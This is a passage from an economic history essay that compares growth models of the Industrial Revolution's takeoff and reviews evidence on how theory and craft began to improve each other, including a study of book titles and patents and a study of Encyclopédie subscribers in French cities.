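- e = 0 if g is at or below ĝ
- e > 0, and rising with g, if g is above ĝ

Here e is education per child, g is the rate at which technology improves from one generation to the next, and ĝ is the rate at which schooling begins to be worthwhile. Technical progress depends in turn on education and on L, the size of the population:

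g = g(e, L)

Education and a larger population both speed up progress, because educated people invent more and a larger population has more ideas and more customers for them. Progress is slow but positive even if nobody goes to school.

These two relationships can keep a society without schools for a very long time. In the table, which uses invented numbers, parents pay for schooling only if technology improves by more than 5 per cent a generation, and an educated workforce adds 3 percentage points to that rate.

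| Population | Progress without schooling | Progress with schooling | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1% | 4% | No schooling |
| Medium | 4% | 7% | Either |
| Large | 6% | 9% | Schooling |

In a small population, parents do not school their children, because even an educated generation would not produce enough progress to make schooling worthwhile for the next. The economy settles into a stagnant equilibrium in which technology improves slowly and population grows just fast enough to keep income flat. But each generation is slightly larger than the last, so progress gradually speeds up. Once the population reaches a medium size, a society that already had schools would keep them, but one without schools would start them only after a shock. When progress without schooling exceeds 5 per cent, the stagnant equilibrium disappears. Parents begin to educate their children, who speed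 up progress, and faster progress leads the next generation to invest still more in education.

Population growth first rises, then falls. If a poor parent needs 80 per cent of their working time to earn a subsistence income, the remaining 20 per cent is enough to raise two unschooled children. When wages rise and subsistence takes only 70 per cent, the parent has time for three. Beyond that point, the parent spends extra income on consumption, and faster progress leads to fewer, better educated children. Galor and Weil's figures for Western Europe fit the early part of this pattern. Total output grew by 0.3 per cent a year from 1500 to 1700 and 0.6 per cent from 1700 to 1820, and population grew about two-thirds as fast in both periods.

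On this view, Malthusian absorption helped cause the takeoff. Population growth used up the gains from better technique and kept income flat for centuries, but the extra people also made the next improvements come sooner.

Galor and Weil considered letting the return to schooling depend on the level of technology instead of how fast it improves. The takeoff would then come even if population never grew. They preferred to use the rate of improvement because the alternative implies that new technology favoured skilled workers throughout history, and some machines of the Industrial Revolution favoured unskilled workers.

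### When factories beat farms

Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott use a threshold that is closer to a stock of knowledge. In Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, which also appeared in a final version in 2002, people can make the same good in two ways:

- farm output = F × K^φ × N^μ × L^(1−φ−μ)
- factory output = M × K^θ × N^(1−θ)

K is capital, N is labour and L is land. F and M are the productivity of farms and factories, and both grow at steady rates for reasons outside the model. The exponents φ, μ and θ measure how much each input contributes. Factories need no land, so an economy of factories can expand with its population without running into Malthus's problem.

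People know about the factory technology from the start, but nobody uses it until it can at least cover its costs. The condition for adoption is:

M > (r/θ)^θ × (w/(1−θ))^(1−θ)

Here r is the cost of hiring a unit of capital and w is the wage. The right-hand side is the cost of making one unit of output in a factory whose productivity is 1. Suppose r is 3.2, w is 4.8 and θ is 0.4. The cost is then 8^0.4 × 8^0.6 = 8, so a factory would need productivity above 8 to make a profit. Hansen and Prescott assume that factory productivity grows by 51.8 per cent in each 35-year generation. Starting from 1, it reaches 8.06 after five generations, or 175 years, and its growth has no effect on income during that time.

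The takeoff has to come eventually because the left-hand side of the condition grows without limit, while the right-hand side stays fixed as long as everyone farms. During that time, population growth absorbs the gains in farm productivity and keeps wages and the cost of capital constant. Once factories become profitable, farms' share of labour and capital falls below 1 per cent within three generations.

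The weak point of Hansen and Prescott's model is its assumption that industrial technology improves even while nobody uses it. They chose its growth rate, about 1.2 per cent a year, to match the growth of rich countries after the Second World War. Farm productivity in the model grows by only about 0.09 per cent a year, so the unused technology improves about thirteen times as fast as farming. Some useful knowledge did accumulate before it was used. Torricelli's work on air pressure, for example, made a steam engine more feasible long before anyone had one. But makers of watches and spinning machines found many of their improvements by making and using them.

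The model fits the evidence on land better. It predicts that land will become less important as factories replace farms, and the value of American farmland fell from 88 per cent of annual output in 1870 to 9 per cent in 1990. Bouscasse and colleagues found the same change beginning in England after 1760.

### When there are enough scholars

Neither model has any scientists in it. Holger Strulik and Katharina Werner, at the University of Göttingen, object that uneducated workers are unlikely to have come up with the calendar or the sextant. In their own model, Strulik and Werner (2014), in *Elite Education, Mass Education, and the Transition To Modern Growth*, a small educated elite advances technology in the course of its other work:

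increase in B per generation = S^λ

B is the technology that people have learned by doing, S is the combined skill of scholars and engineers, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. If the elite stays the same size, it adds the same amount to technology in every generation, so the percentage growth rate keeps falling. This is the 1,800-year case from the waiting-time example.

Faster growth requires firms that pay for research, and they appear only when scholars are plentiful enough:

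S > η / [δ × (α + η) × (1 − α − η)]

Here α and η are the shares of output that go to ordinary workers and to scholars who help produce goods, and δ is the productivity of research. Strulik and Werner set both shares at 0.25. Research then starts when S passes 3.33 if δ is 0.30, or 2.38 if δ is 0.42. Below the threshold, every scholar is worth more as an engineer, lawyer or administrator than as a full-time researcher.

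Scholars stay scarce because schooling depends on family as well as talent. Without compulsory schooling, a child receives an education only if:

γ × τ × β × θ > 1

In this condition, γ is the weight people give to the future, τ is the length of adult life in units of 20 years, β is family background and θ is ability. With Strulik and Werner's values for Sweden, a talented child of uneducated parents gets schooling only if adult life after 25 lasts more than about 27 years. A less talented child of educated parents needs only 18.5 years. If expected adult life falls between these two thresholds, all children of the educated elite get schooling, while even talented children of uneducated parents get none.

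A society can remain in this state indefinitely, because small disturbances die out. Strulik and Werner describe two ways of leaving it. In one, compulsory schooling comes first, as in Prussia, which introduced it in 1763 and industrialised from about 1830. In the model, schooling lengthens lives, and longer lives make further schooling worthwhile. In their simulation of Sweden, a schooling law in 1840 leads talented children of uneducated parents to seek more education from 1860, and firms begin research around 1900.

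In England the order was reversed, with research starting before mass schooling. Strulik and Werner assume that δ jumped from 0.30 to 0.42 in 1760, perhaps because of the Enlightenment or a reform of patents. Research begins at once but remains an elite activity for about a century, until ordinary families earn enough to afford school. The same jump would have had no effect in Sweden, whose economy was a fifth the size of England's and had too few scholars.

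### When work habits are strong enough

The press made technical books cheaper, but much of what printers sold was religious. Hugh-Jones and Tvede, in *Technology of cultural transmission I*, argue that religious books had to come first. Conduct manuals and catechisms taught readers to work hard, save and deal honestly. Perhaps a million catechisms circulated in early seventeenth-century England. Employers had good reason to want servants who had absorbed these lessons, because they could rarely supervise them closely. They complained of "eye-service", which meant working only while the master was watching.

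In the model, people choose between unskilled work and skilled work in a modern sector. They choose skilled work, and start to buy technical books, when:

φ × C × E × Z^(βs − βu) > 1

E is the stock of technical knowledge, and C measures how effectively books turn it into skill. Z is industriousness, meaning how far society values and supports hard work. The exponent βs − βu measures how much industriousness helps skilled workers more than unskilled ones. φ is a number below 1 that accounts for the time spent on technical education.

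Industriousness changes from one generation to the next:

next Z = (1 − δ) × Z + τ × B × n^β × Z^β

Here δ is the share that fades in each generation, n is the time people spend acquiring good habits, B is how well religious reading instils them, and τ and β are constants. Because β is less than 1, industriousness has a ceiling. Technical knowledge can grow without limit, but only when people study it. Nobody studies it until skilled work pays, so E stays constant until then.

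Suppose, with invented numbers, that β and βs − βu are both 0.5, that Z starts at 1 and that the left-hand side of the first condition is 0.6. The printing press then doubles B and leaves C unchanged. The ceiling on Z rises from 1 to 4, and since the square root of 4 is 2, the left-hand side climbs towards 1.2. If a fifth of industriousness fades in each generation, the left-hand side passes 1 after eleven generations. At 30 years per generation, the takeoff comes 330 years after the printing press, and technical knowledge does not grow at all in between.

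If the left-hand side had started at 0.4, it would have risen towards 0.8 and stopped. The society would have had printing presses and hard-working people, but it would never have industrialised.

### Which models make the takeoff inevitable

| Model | What builds up beforehand | What starts the takeoff | Is it inevitable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galor and Weil | Population, and with it the speed of progress | Progress fast enough to make schooling pay | Yes, if progress keeps speeding up as population grows |
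| Hansen and Prescott | Productivity of a technology nobody uses | Factories that can cover their costs | Yes, unless policy holds the technology back |
| Strulik and Werner | Technology, but too slowly to matter | Compulsory schooling or more productive research | No |
| Hugh-Jones and Tvede | Industriousness | Skilled work that pays better than unskilled work | No |

Both models guarantee eventual growth only under certain assumptions. Galor and Weil assume that each increase in population speeds up progress by less than the one before. Progress could therefore level off before it reached ĝ, leaving the economy stagnant for ever, so they also assume that a large enough population gets past this threshold. Hansen and Prescott leave out institutions, but acknowledge that policies which keep factory productivity low could determine whether and when an industrial revolution happens. They suggest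 this as a reason England industrialised before China, which may have had more usable knowledge.

Hansen and Prescott's model is the only one in which the accumulation of knowledge is enough by itself to start sustained growth. Galor and Weil's model also requires a growing population. In the other two models, knowledge is necessary for sustained growth but not sufficient, and a society can have scholars or printers indefinitely without a takeoff. Choosing between the models would therefore largely settle whether Europe's knowledge was sufficient.

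### Did schooling come too late?

Galor and Weil's theory relies on mass schooling and smaller families, but in Britain both arrived well after income per person began to grow. They cite the schooling and fertility figures themselves. People born in England and Wales between 1801 and 1805 had an average of 2.3 years of schooling. The average rose to 5.2 years for those born in the early 1850s and 9.1 for those born around 1900. Fertility peaked in 1871, when British income per person had already been growing by about 1 per cent a year for half a century. Births per thousand women of childbearing age then fell by 29 per cent between the 1870s and the first decade of the twentieth century.

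Galor replies by dividing the Industrial Revolution into two phases. *From Stagnation to Growth* (Galor 2004) places the growing importance of education in the second phase, and *Fertility and Growth* (Galor 2012) dates the worldwide fall in fertility from the end of the nineteenth century. This is a good answer for fertility, since the model implies that population growth speeds up before it slows down, but it is less convincing for schooling. In the model, only a larger population can speed up progress before parents start to pay for education, and population grew too gradually to explain the cluster of inventions that began in the 1760s.

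A better reply would have to show that skill already mattered in the first phase. Galor (2024) restates the theory in *Unified Growth Theory* and cites research on this, including a study of human capital and steam engines. Strulik and Werner avoid the difficulty by letting a small elite do the early research, but they still hold that the high growth rates of the twentieth century needed mass education.

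For Sweden, they treat 90 per cent of the population as uneducated until the schooling law of 1840, yet by one estimate nearly all Swedes could already read, though far fewer could write. The model cannot represent what many Swedes had evidently learned outside formal schools.

### Other evidence against the models

England's population was no larger in 1630 than in 1300, but Hansen and Prescott assume that population grew by 0.3 per cent a year before 1800, which would have multiplied it by 2.7 between those dates. The Black Death explains some of the shortfall, but productivity was not rising either, so there was little to support a larger population.

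Flat productivity before 1600 is also hard to reconcile with Hugh-Jones and Tvede's model, in which the press makes workers more productive as soon as it makes religious reading more effective, well before the takeoff. They could answer that books took a long time to reach most English households, and that the longer working year found by Humphries and Weisdorf looks very much like growing industriousness. Their claim that technical knowledge stood still until the takeoff is harder to defend, because De Courson and colleagues find that scientific output per head rose steadily from 1300. Books on technology and agriculture fit the model better, since their numbers took off only after 1750.

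Hugh-Jones and Tvede also have to show that people bought religious books to change their behaviour and not simply because they liked them. They point to readers who studied a single book for a year, and to devotional manuals that set out daily routines for reading. But the people of Württemberg owned plenty of religious books and stayed poor. The model can accommodate both outcomes by supposing that the English reached the threshold and the people of Württemberg never did. Hugh-Jones and Tvede agree that they need more direct tests, and suggest measuring how the content of early texts changed. One such study found that plays put more emphasis on cooperation in the years before the English Civil War.

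### Why one takeoff cannot decide between them

Matching the date of the takeoff does not test these models, because their users can change the date they produce. Strulik and Werner chose the cost of schooling and the importance of family background so that mass education in England would begin at about the right time, and they added the jump of 1760 themselves. Hansen and Prescott start their simulation a few generations before factories become profitable. Nobody knows how much industriousness fades in each generation, but in the invented example for Hugh-Jones and Tvede's model, the wait is 330 years if a fifth fades and 180 years if two-fifths does.

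Researchers cannot set these numbers using some countries and test them on others, because there has been only one independent takeoff. Later countries could import technology, which is why Galor and Weil accept that their model does not fully apply to countries developing today. Researchers therefore have only that one case for testing at least four explanations.

Comparing countries before 1800 helps a little in testing the theory. If a larger population means faster progress, China should have taken off long before England. Galor and Weil allow differences in culture and policy to change the date of a country's takeoff. They could also argue that ideas crossed borders within Europe, which would make Europe's population the relevant one. Both responses are reasonable, but each makes the theory harder to refute. In *Galor's Unified Growth Theory*, a largely favourable review, the economist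 Jason Collins (2013) raised the same question about England and China and worried that such models may be trying "to explain too much".

Galor sees this breadth as a strength. He argues that a theory covering stagnation, takeoff and modern growth has to fit the evidence from all three, whereas one based on the past century alone may not last. The argument is sound as far as it goes. Getting income, population, schooling and fertility in the right order with a single model is harder than getting only income right, and Galor and Weil's model gets most of that order right. But the order was well known before they built the model. Strulik and Werner likewise count it as an achievement that one framework can produce both the Prussian and the English sequence, but because it allows either, nobody in 1750 could have used it to predict which to expect.

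These models are easier to test when they predict something besides the date growth began. Hansen and Prescott's model implies that techniques improved greatly before anyone used them. Galor and Weil's implies that parents responded to faster technical change by paying for more schooling, which researchers can check region by region. Strulik and Werner's implies that the supply of scholars limited research, and Hugh-Jones and Tvede's implies that devout readers became better workers before they started buying technical books.

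## How theory and craft began to improve each other

Mokyr explains the takeoff by how theory and craft affected each other, whereas the threshold models treat useful knowledge as a quantity that builds up. In his account, growth became self-sustaining only when advances in theory (propositional knowledge) made craft (prescriptive knowledge) more productive, and advances in craft did the same for theory. Before then, Europeans could publish books and make discoveries for centuries with little effect on income.

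### Why techniques stop improving

Every technique relies on some knowledge of nature, which *Why Was the Industrial Revolution a European Phenomenon?* (Mokyr, 2002) calls the technique's epistemic base. The base is narrow if people know little more than that the technique works, as with Lind's use of lemons to treat scurvy, and wide if they understand why it works.

A wide base of knowledge makes improvements easier to find because people can rule out more of what would fail. Suppose a dyer can vary five things, such as the temperature and the choice of salt, and each has four settings. That gives 1,024 combinations to try. If chemists discover that three of the five make no difference, only 16 remain.

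According to Mokyr, ships, firearms, pumps and textile machines all improved in bursts before 1750. After each breakthrough, craftsmen refined the new technique, and further improvements became harder to find. The problem was that nobody understood the theory behind these techniques. If only the craftsmen had been ignorant of it, that would not have mattered much, since plenty of people today use techniques they do not understand.

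The electric telegraph is one of Mokyr's examples of the later pattern. Hans Christian Oersted used the steady current from Alessandro Volta's battery to discover, around 1820, that electricity moves a compass needle. Inventors used that discovery to build telegraphs. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then became interested in the telegraph and improved both the theory and the equipment.

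Mokyr's claim about ceilings does not fit every older craft. English watchmaking, for example, kept improving for more than a century. The claim is more convincing for techniques such as steelmaking, where a craftsman could not see what was going wrong.

### Waterwheels

People have used waterwheels since the first century BC (Viollet 2017, *From the water wheel to turbines and hydroelectricity*). In an undershot wheel, a stream pushes against the blades at the bottom. In an overshot wheel, water pours into buckets near the top and its weight turns the wheel. A wheel's efficiency is the share of the water's power that it passes on to the mill.

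Waterwheel builders traditionally worked by trial and error. According to the historian Terry Reynolds, whose research Koschnick summarises, they asked whether a wheel would work if they built it a certain way, and whether changing one part would improve it. Every wheel stood on its own stream, so it was hard to know whether a better result came from the design or from the water.

The first mathematical theory was little help. In 1704 the French mathematician Antoine Parent assumed that the force on an undershot wheel depends on the square of the difference between the speed of the stream, V, and the speed of the blades, v. Power is force times speed, so:

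power ∝ (V − v)² × v

By Parent's calculation, a wheel delivers the most power when its blades move at a third of the stream's speed, and it then captures 4/27, or 15 per cent, of the stream's power. He assumed that the force on the blades was proportional to the square of the water's speed relative to them, which suits a single blade in open water. On a wheel in a narrow channel, nearly all the water hits one blade or another, so the force is proportional to the relative speed itself. The best blade speed is then half that of the stream, and the maximum efficiency is 50 per cent. A miller who followed Parent's advice on speed would have lost only a ninth of the power the wheel could deliver. Parent's more serious error was the maximum of 15 per cent, which made a mediocre wheel look close to perfect.

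The English engineer John Smeaton settled much of the question by measurement. He built a model wheel in 1752, according to the Science Museum Group's *Smeaton's Apparatus for Determining the Efficiency of Water Wheels*. The wheel wound up a weight, so Smeaton could compare the work it did with the work the falling water could have done. He changed the flow, the height of the water and the load one at a time, a method engineers now call parameter variation. He presented the results in May 1759 in *An experimental Enquiry concerning the natural Powers of Water and Wind*.

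Scientific American's *Overshot Wheels* reports that undershot wheels delivered at best about a third of the water's power, more than twice Parent's maximum. Overshot wheels delivered between 52 and 76 per cent, or about two-thirds on average. A mill owner with an overshot wheel could therefore get twice as much work from the same water falling the same distance.

Theorists were also correcting their mistakes. According to the University of Houston, Johann Euler, son of the mathematician Leonhard Euler, used a correct analysis at about the same time to conclude that overshot wheels were better than undershot ones. In the 1760s Jean-Charles de Borda worked out a better theory of undershot wheels, and Jean-Victor Poncelet later used it to design one with curved blades. Traditional wheels had an efficiency of about 30 to 40 per cent, while Smeaton's and Poncelet's designs reached 60 to 80 per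 cent.

Part of this gain came from choosing the better of two old designs, since overshot wheels had existed for centuries. Smeaton also had no full theory of moving water. He used theorists' methods of measurement to answer a question they had failed to settle, and they then had his results to explain.

### When theory was wrong

Builders in other trades also relied on mistaken theory. Before Galileo published his analysis in 1638, they often assumed that they could safely enlarge a bridge or ship by scaling up every part in proportion, and some of the enlarged structures failed. Doubling every dimension of a bridge increases its weight eightfold but the cross-section of its beams only fourfold, so each square centimetre of beam has to carry twice the load.

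Followers of Aristotle believed that nature abhors a vacuum, which implied that a suction pump could raise water to any height. In practice, suction pumps could not raise it more than about 10 metres. This practical problem puzzled natural philosophers and helped lead Torricelli to discover air pressure.

Mistakes could also pass from craft to theory. Early telescopes made stars look like small discs. Astronomers who thought the discs showed the stars' true size calculated that the stars would have to be implausibly large if the Earth moved round the Sun, and some used this as an argument against Copernicus.

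### Measuring influence from book titles

A few well-chosen inventions cannot show that theory and craft generally began to help each other. In a study revised in November 2026, Koschnick tested Mokyr's claim using the English title catalogue and patents from 1700 onwards. Book titles of the period averaged about 55 words and often summarised the contents. In a sample of 214 seventeenth-century books with full texts, the titles predicted the contents well.

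Koschnick used a language model to convert each title into a list of 768 numbers, so that titles with similar meanings have similar lists. About 70 per cent of the model's original training text dates from before 1800, and Koschnick trained it further on the titles and patents. This matters because words change meaning. In the eighteenth century, for example, a "fire engine" was a steam engine.

A title counts as innovative if later titles in its field resemble it more than earlier ones did:

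innovation = similarity to later titles / similarity to earlier titles

Koschnick averaged each book's similarity to the 20 most similar titles from the next 20 years, and did the same for the 20 most similar titles already published in the field. A hypothetical book with averages of 0.66 for later titles and 0.55 for earlier ones would score 1.2.

The second measure is the spillover, which is how much a title draws on the other kind of knowledge:

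spillover = the title's similarity to recent titles of the other kind / its peers' similarity to those titles

A book's peers are the 20 most similar titles from the previous 20 years in the same field. A book on brewing has a high spillover if it is closer to recent chemistry than its peers were.

Koschnick then estimated this equation:

ln(innovation) = β × ln(spillover) + adjustments for subject, year and length

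The coefficient β can differ between twenty-year periods. A title with twice the spillover of another has predicted innovation 2^β times as high. For technical titles in 1760–1779, β was 0.146, so doubling the spillover raises predicted innovation by 10.6 per cent (2^0.146 = 1.106).

### From negative to positive

The table converts Koschnick's coefficients into the difference in innovation associated with a doubling of spillovers. Technical titles include patents from 1720. The series ends in 1779 because the innovation measure uses data from the following 20 years.

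| Period | Technical titles drawing on theory | Scientific titles drawing on craft |
|---|---|---|
| 1660–1679 | −10.1% | −1.0% |
| 1680–1699 | −11.2% | +1.0% |
| 1700–1719 | −8.1% | −1.3% |
| 1720–1739 | −0.5% | +1.5% |
| 1740–1759 | +8.8% | +9.5% |
| 1760–1779 | +10.6% | +8.3% |

The negative figures for technical titles are statistically significant only between 1680 and 1719. From 1740, the figures are clearly positive in both directions, as Mokyr's account predicts.

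The difference in spillover between two books is usually much smaller than a doubling. Among printed technical titles, a difference of one standard deviation means about 31 per cent more spillover, which was associated with only about 4 per cent more innovation in 1760–1779.

The results for 784 patents are similar, but the relationship appears later. There was no clear relationship before 1760, but in 1760–1779 a doubling of spillovers from theory was associated with 9.4 per cent more innovation. The figure for applied physics alone was 9.1 per cent. The relationship was strongest in industries such as engines, metallurgy, mining, glass and pottery, and there was no significant effect in textiles.

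Koschnick tested whether all authors were just starting to write in a similar way by repeating the calculation with spillovers from fields that should not have helped, such as poetry, drama and law. None showed the same rise. In the broadest version, with 45 such comparisons, none was as large as the real effect in 1760–1779. If the real field were no different from the others, it would rank first of the 46 by chance about 2 per cent of the time. In 1740–1759 one field, medicine, did have a larger effect on scientific titles, but medicine is a science that Koschnick had left out.

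Koschnick also had a modern language model rewrite every title in a simpler style, which replaced more than half of the words. The results after 1740 were still positive, although some earlier results changed. When Koschnick shuffled the publication years at random, the effects disappeared, so the growing number of books did not cause them.

### How far to trust the test

The negative result before 1720 is the least secure. Ten of the 717 technical titles from 1660 to 1719 account for more than a third of it. They include a collection of royal recipes and remedies, a Byzantine work on farming and a description of a giant burning glass that could melt metal but had no practical use. The negative result came mainly from astronomy (which included almanacs and astrology), mathematics and encyclopedias. Spillovers from applied physics and chemistry were never clearly harmful. The figures therefore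 suggest that technical authors who borrowed from old learning had little influence on later writers, but they do not show that false theory harmed builders.

The measures are also very noisy. For patents from 1720 to 1799, the innovation score has a correlation of only 0.02 with the number of later citations. For books, its correlation with the number of editions is 0.07. Historical citations are too rare to check the spillover measure directly, so Koschnick compared it with how much each author published in the other kind of knowledge, and found a correlation of 0.04. Random errors usually hide a relationship rather than create one, so they are unlikely to explain the rise after 1740, but they do make its exact size doubtful.

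Koschnick describes the results as associations between titles, not as proof that borrowing caused innovation. An able author might both read widely and write influential books, which could produce a positive relationship in any one period but would not easily explain why it appeared around 1740. Influential books were also not always correct. Alexander Ross's attack on Kenelm Digby's natural philosophy has one of the highest scores in applied physics, probably because Digby's subject became important.

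Even if the effects are causal, they may be too weak to sustain growth. If we multiply the coefficients for 1760–1779 along a chain, a 1 per cent advance in theory would lead to a 0.146 per cent advance in craft, which would lead to a further advance in theory of 0.146 × 0.114 = 0.017 per cent. A loop that weak would die out almost at once. This calculation is only a rough guide, because the scores compare wording and do not measure amounts of knowledge. Koschnick's evidence concerns when theory and craft began to improve each other, and it leaves open whether they did so strongly enough to sustain growth.

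The study also covers only England, because publishers in France and Germany did not print such long titles. Without a comparison, we cannot know whether theory and craft were also improving each other in countries that industrialised later.

### Did early industry need science?

Historians have argued for decades about how much the Industrial Revolution owed to science. Margaret Jacob gives Newtonian mechanics a central role, but Deirdre McCloskey and others strongly disagree. Cormac Ó Gráda points out that most of the leading inventor-entrepreneurs came from modest, artisan backgrounds. The chemist Joseph Black described Henry Cort, who invented an important process for refining iron, as a plain Englishman "without Science".

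Chlorine bleaching is an example of theory improving craft. The French chemist Claude Berthollet discovered how to bleach cloth with chlorine, and James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton learned of the process on a visit to France in the winter of 1786–87. Charles Tennant later combined chlorine with lime, and built a huge chemical works in Glasgow after 1799. Science supplied the essential idea, but Mokyr notes that Scottish chemists took fourteen years to turn it into a successful industrial product.

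Koschnick's results by industry suggest that both sides are partly right. Theory seems to have helped inventors of engines and pottery, but not inventors of textile machines, which fits Cardwell's remark about Archimedes and the cotton machines. But the study covers only 784 patents, spread across many industries, so it could easily have missed a modest effect in textiles. Cotton was the most dynamic industry of the period, so its early growth is a problem for the view that scientific theory started the Industrial Revolution.

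Mokyr argues that science contributed little to industry in the late eighteenth century but much more in the nineteenth, and that without this increase the Industrial Revolution would have faded like earlier bursts of growth. This argument is consistent with cotton machines having owed little to science. It is also hard to test, since nobody can observe the nineteenth century without its science.

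Morgan Kelly and Cormac Ó Gráda argue that theory and craft were linked by practical mathematics, the working knowledge of navigators, surveyors and instrument makers. Navigators needed accurate instruments, and the people who made them learned to cut and measure metal with the precision that machine builders later needed. On this view, a craftsman could benefit from science without learning any theory, because science reached the workshop as a way of measuring.

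Navigation also shows how mathematicians could make theory usable. With Tobias Mayer's astronomical method, a sailor needed four hours of calculation to find a ship's longitude. The Astronomer Royal, Nevil Maskelyne, employed people to do most of the arithmetic in advance and published the results in tables, which cut the sailor's work to 30 minutes.

Koschnick tested the importance of measurement by scoring how closely each title resembled phrases such as "precise instruments" and "calibration". Between 1740 and 1779, a doubling of spillovers from theory was associated with 7.4 per cent more innovation for an average technical title, and 9.6 per cent more for one that scored a standard deviation higher on measurement. For scientific titles that drew on craft, Newtonian mechanics and the experimental method seemed to matter more. These methods are hard to separate, partly because Koschnick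 also used "measurement" as one of the terms for the scientific method.

### How a late start produces a long lag

A simple example shows why it matters whether theory and craft improve together. Suppose current understanding sets a ceiling on how good a technique can become. The technique's quality starts at 1, the ceiling starts at 1.5, and each generation of craftsmen closes half the remaining gap. In one society the ceiling never moves, while in the other, scientists learn from each improvement and raise the ceiling to 1.5 times the technique's new level.

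| Generations | Fixed ceiling | Rising ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.38 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 1.44 | 1.95 |
| 5 | 1.48 | 3.05 |
| 10 | 1.50 | 9.31 |

The two societies look identical after one generation, but by the tenth, the technique is six times as good in the society with a rising ceiling. This is why Mokyr considers the inventions of the 1760s to 1790s less remarkable than the continued progress after 1820. An observer in 1800 could not have known whether the latest burst of invention would fade.

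In this example, a society could also publish more science every year without raising the ceiling if the science had no bearing on what craftsmen did. If theory and craft began to improve each other in England around 1740, as Koschnick's figures suggest, then about 290 of the 350 years between Gutenberg's press and the rise in income had already passed. Improvements could plausibly have taken the remaining 60 years to spread from a few industries to the wider economy.

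The mutual improvement of theory and craft cannot explain all the growth before 1800. Bouscasse and colleagues find that English productivity began to grow around 1600, well over a century before Koschnick's coefficients turn positive, so something else must have started that growth. Mutual improvement better explains why growth sped up in the nineteenth century and did not stop.

It also raises the question of why the change came around 1740. Perhaps theory had only just become good enough to be useful. Mokyr's account would then be another threshold model, in which knowledge is sufficient for growth once it reaches a certain quality, rather than a certain quantity. Or perhaps theory was already good enough, but the people who could have used it did not know about it. Growth would then have required more contact between theorists and craftsmen, which Mokyr thinks increased greatly during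 what he calls the Industrial Enlightenment.

Koschnick found that applied physics had no clear effect on technical titles before 1740 and a strong one afterwards. The change could have come from better physics or from more people reading it. Newton's *Principia* was already more than 50 years old by then, which favours the second explanation. But several influential technical works after 1740 drew on electricity and chemistry, where much of the theory was new.

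China offers an example of knowledge without enough contact between theory and craft. In the late eleventh century Su Sung built a highly sophisticated water-driven clock there, but no trade of clockmakers grew up to copy and improve it, and the knowledge behind it disappeared. Mokyr therefore considers a minimum of theory necessary but not sufficient for a new technique, because the people who have the knowledge may not be interested in production, and those who need it may never learn of it.

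## Engineers, scholars and skilled craftsmen

A new machine such as Su Sung's clock usually needs people to discover the principle it works on, people to design it, and people to build and maintain it. For the steam engine, Torricelli was one of the discoverers, Watt was a designer, and metalworkers made and repaired the parts. People with these skills make up much of a country's upper-tail human capital.

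A shortage of people in any one of these roles can limit how many new machines a country builds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's scholars make enough discoveries each year for ten new machines, but its designers can work out only five and its mechanics can build only two. The country gets two machines a year, and more discoveries would not raise that number unless it also had more mechanics. Europe's scholars and books could therefore have multiplied for centuries with little effect on income if mechanics or designers stayed scarce.

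### Why average schooling could matter little

As late as 1855, only 11 per cent of British children attended primary school. Robert Allen compared European countries and found that literacy was generally unimportant for growth. Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2014), in *Human Capital and Industrialization*, explain this by separating the skills of ordinary workers from those of a small elite. Better-educated workers produce more with any given technique, but manufacturers and engineers choose which technique to use.

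Schooling raises the level of a town's income, but income keeps growing only if technology is advancing and an elite, such as the town's manufacturers, keeps up with it. Take two hypothetical towns where an unschooled worker produces £10 of goods a year. The first educates all its workers, which raises output to £11 each, but nobody there follows new techniques. The second has no schools, but its manufacturers keep up with techniques that improve by 1 per cent a year. After 50 years, a worker produces £11 in the first town and £16.40 in the second. If techniques had not improved, the first town would have stayed ahead.

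The elite was too small to have much effect on average literacy. Alexandra de Pleijt and Jacob Weisdorf classified the occupations of more than 30,000 British workers from the sixteenth to the nineteenth century. Engineers, instrument makers, mechanics and similar craftsmen made up less than 5 per cent of the workforce, even counting the less able ones.

Basic schooling did matter in some industries. In nineteenth-century Prussia, places with more elementary education had more employment in metals and several other industries, though not in textiles.

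### Subscribers to the *Encyclopédie*

To test their theory, Squicciarini and Voigtländer measured the elite in each French city by sales of the *Encyclopédie*, the Enlightenment collection of scientific and technical knowledge. They used sales of a cheaper edition of 1777–79, which still cost 384 livres, about half a year's wages for a carpenter. One of the publishers, Joseph Duplain, secretly kept a list of subscriptions, which records 7,081 sales in France. Of the 193 cities in the study, 85 had subscribers, ranging from 0.5 per thousand inhabitants in Strasbourg to 16.3 in Valence.

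The list names booksellers rather than readers, but a separate list of 137 subscribers survives for Besançon. Half were clergy or nobles, and only 17 per cent were professionals, merchants or manufacturers. Some nobles also ran businesses, so 17 per cent probably understates the share of subscribers with an interest in industry.

The main equation, slightly simplified, is:

city growth = β × ln(1 + subscribers per thousand people) + γ × literacy + controls

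The controls include the city's initial size, its ports and rivers, and whether it had a university or an early press. Between 1750 and 1850, cities with many subscribers (those at the 75th percentile among cities that had any) grew about 35 per cent more than similar cities with none. If a city without subscribers grew by 30 per cent, a similar one with many would have grown by about 75 per cent. Neither literacy nor total book sales by the *Encyclopédie*'s Swiss publisher predicted growth, which suggests that an interest in technical knowledge mattered more than a taste for reading.

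Subscriptions did not predict growth between 1700 and 1750, although there is good evidence that the same cities already had active scientific elites. The theory predicts this if technology was advancing too slowly for an elite to make much difference.

City growth is only a rough guide to income, so Squicciarini and Voigtländer also looked at soldiers' heights. Soldiers were taller in regions with more subscribers in the 1820s, but not before 1750. They were taller in more literate regions in both periods, which fits the idea that schooling raises the level of income but not its growth.

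A survey of some 14,000 French firms in 1839–47 helps to explain how the elite affected production. Squicciarini and Voigtländer used British patents to divide industries into innovative and traditional ones, and wages to measure productivity. In traditional industries, firms in districts with many subscribers paid 2 to 8 per cent more than firms in districts with none. In innovative industries, they paid a further 10 to 14 per cent.

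The link was especially strong in French textiles, although Koschnick found no clear benefit from theory for English textile patents. The two results are compatible because French manufacturers had to learn about existing cotton machines, judge them and get them running, but did not have to invent them.

Squicciarini and Voigtländer use the buyers of the *Encyclopédie* to show where the elite lived, and do not claim that the book itself caused growth. Rosenberger, in a doctoral thesis, uses differences in local booksellers' access to the publishers to argue that encyclopedias did cause cities to grow. If that is right, subscriptions partly measure access to knowledge, and not only the presence of people who already had it.

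### The rise of the engineer

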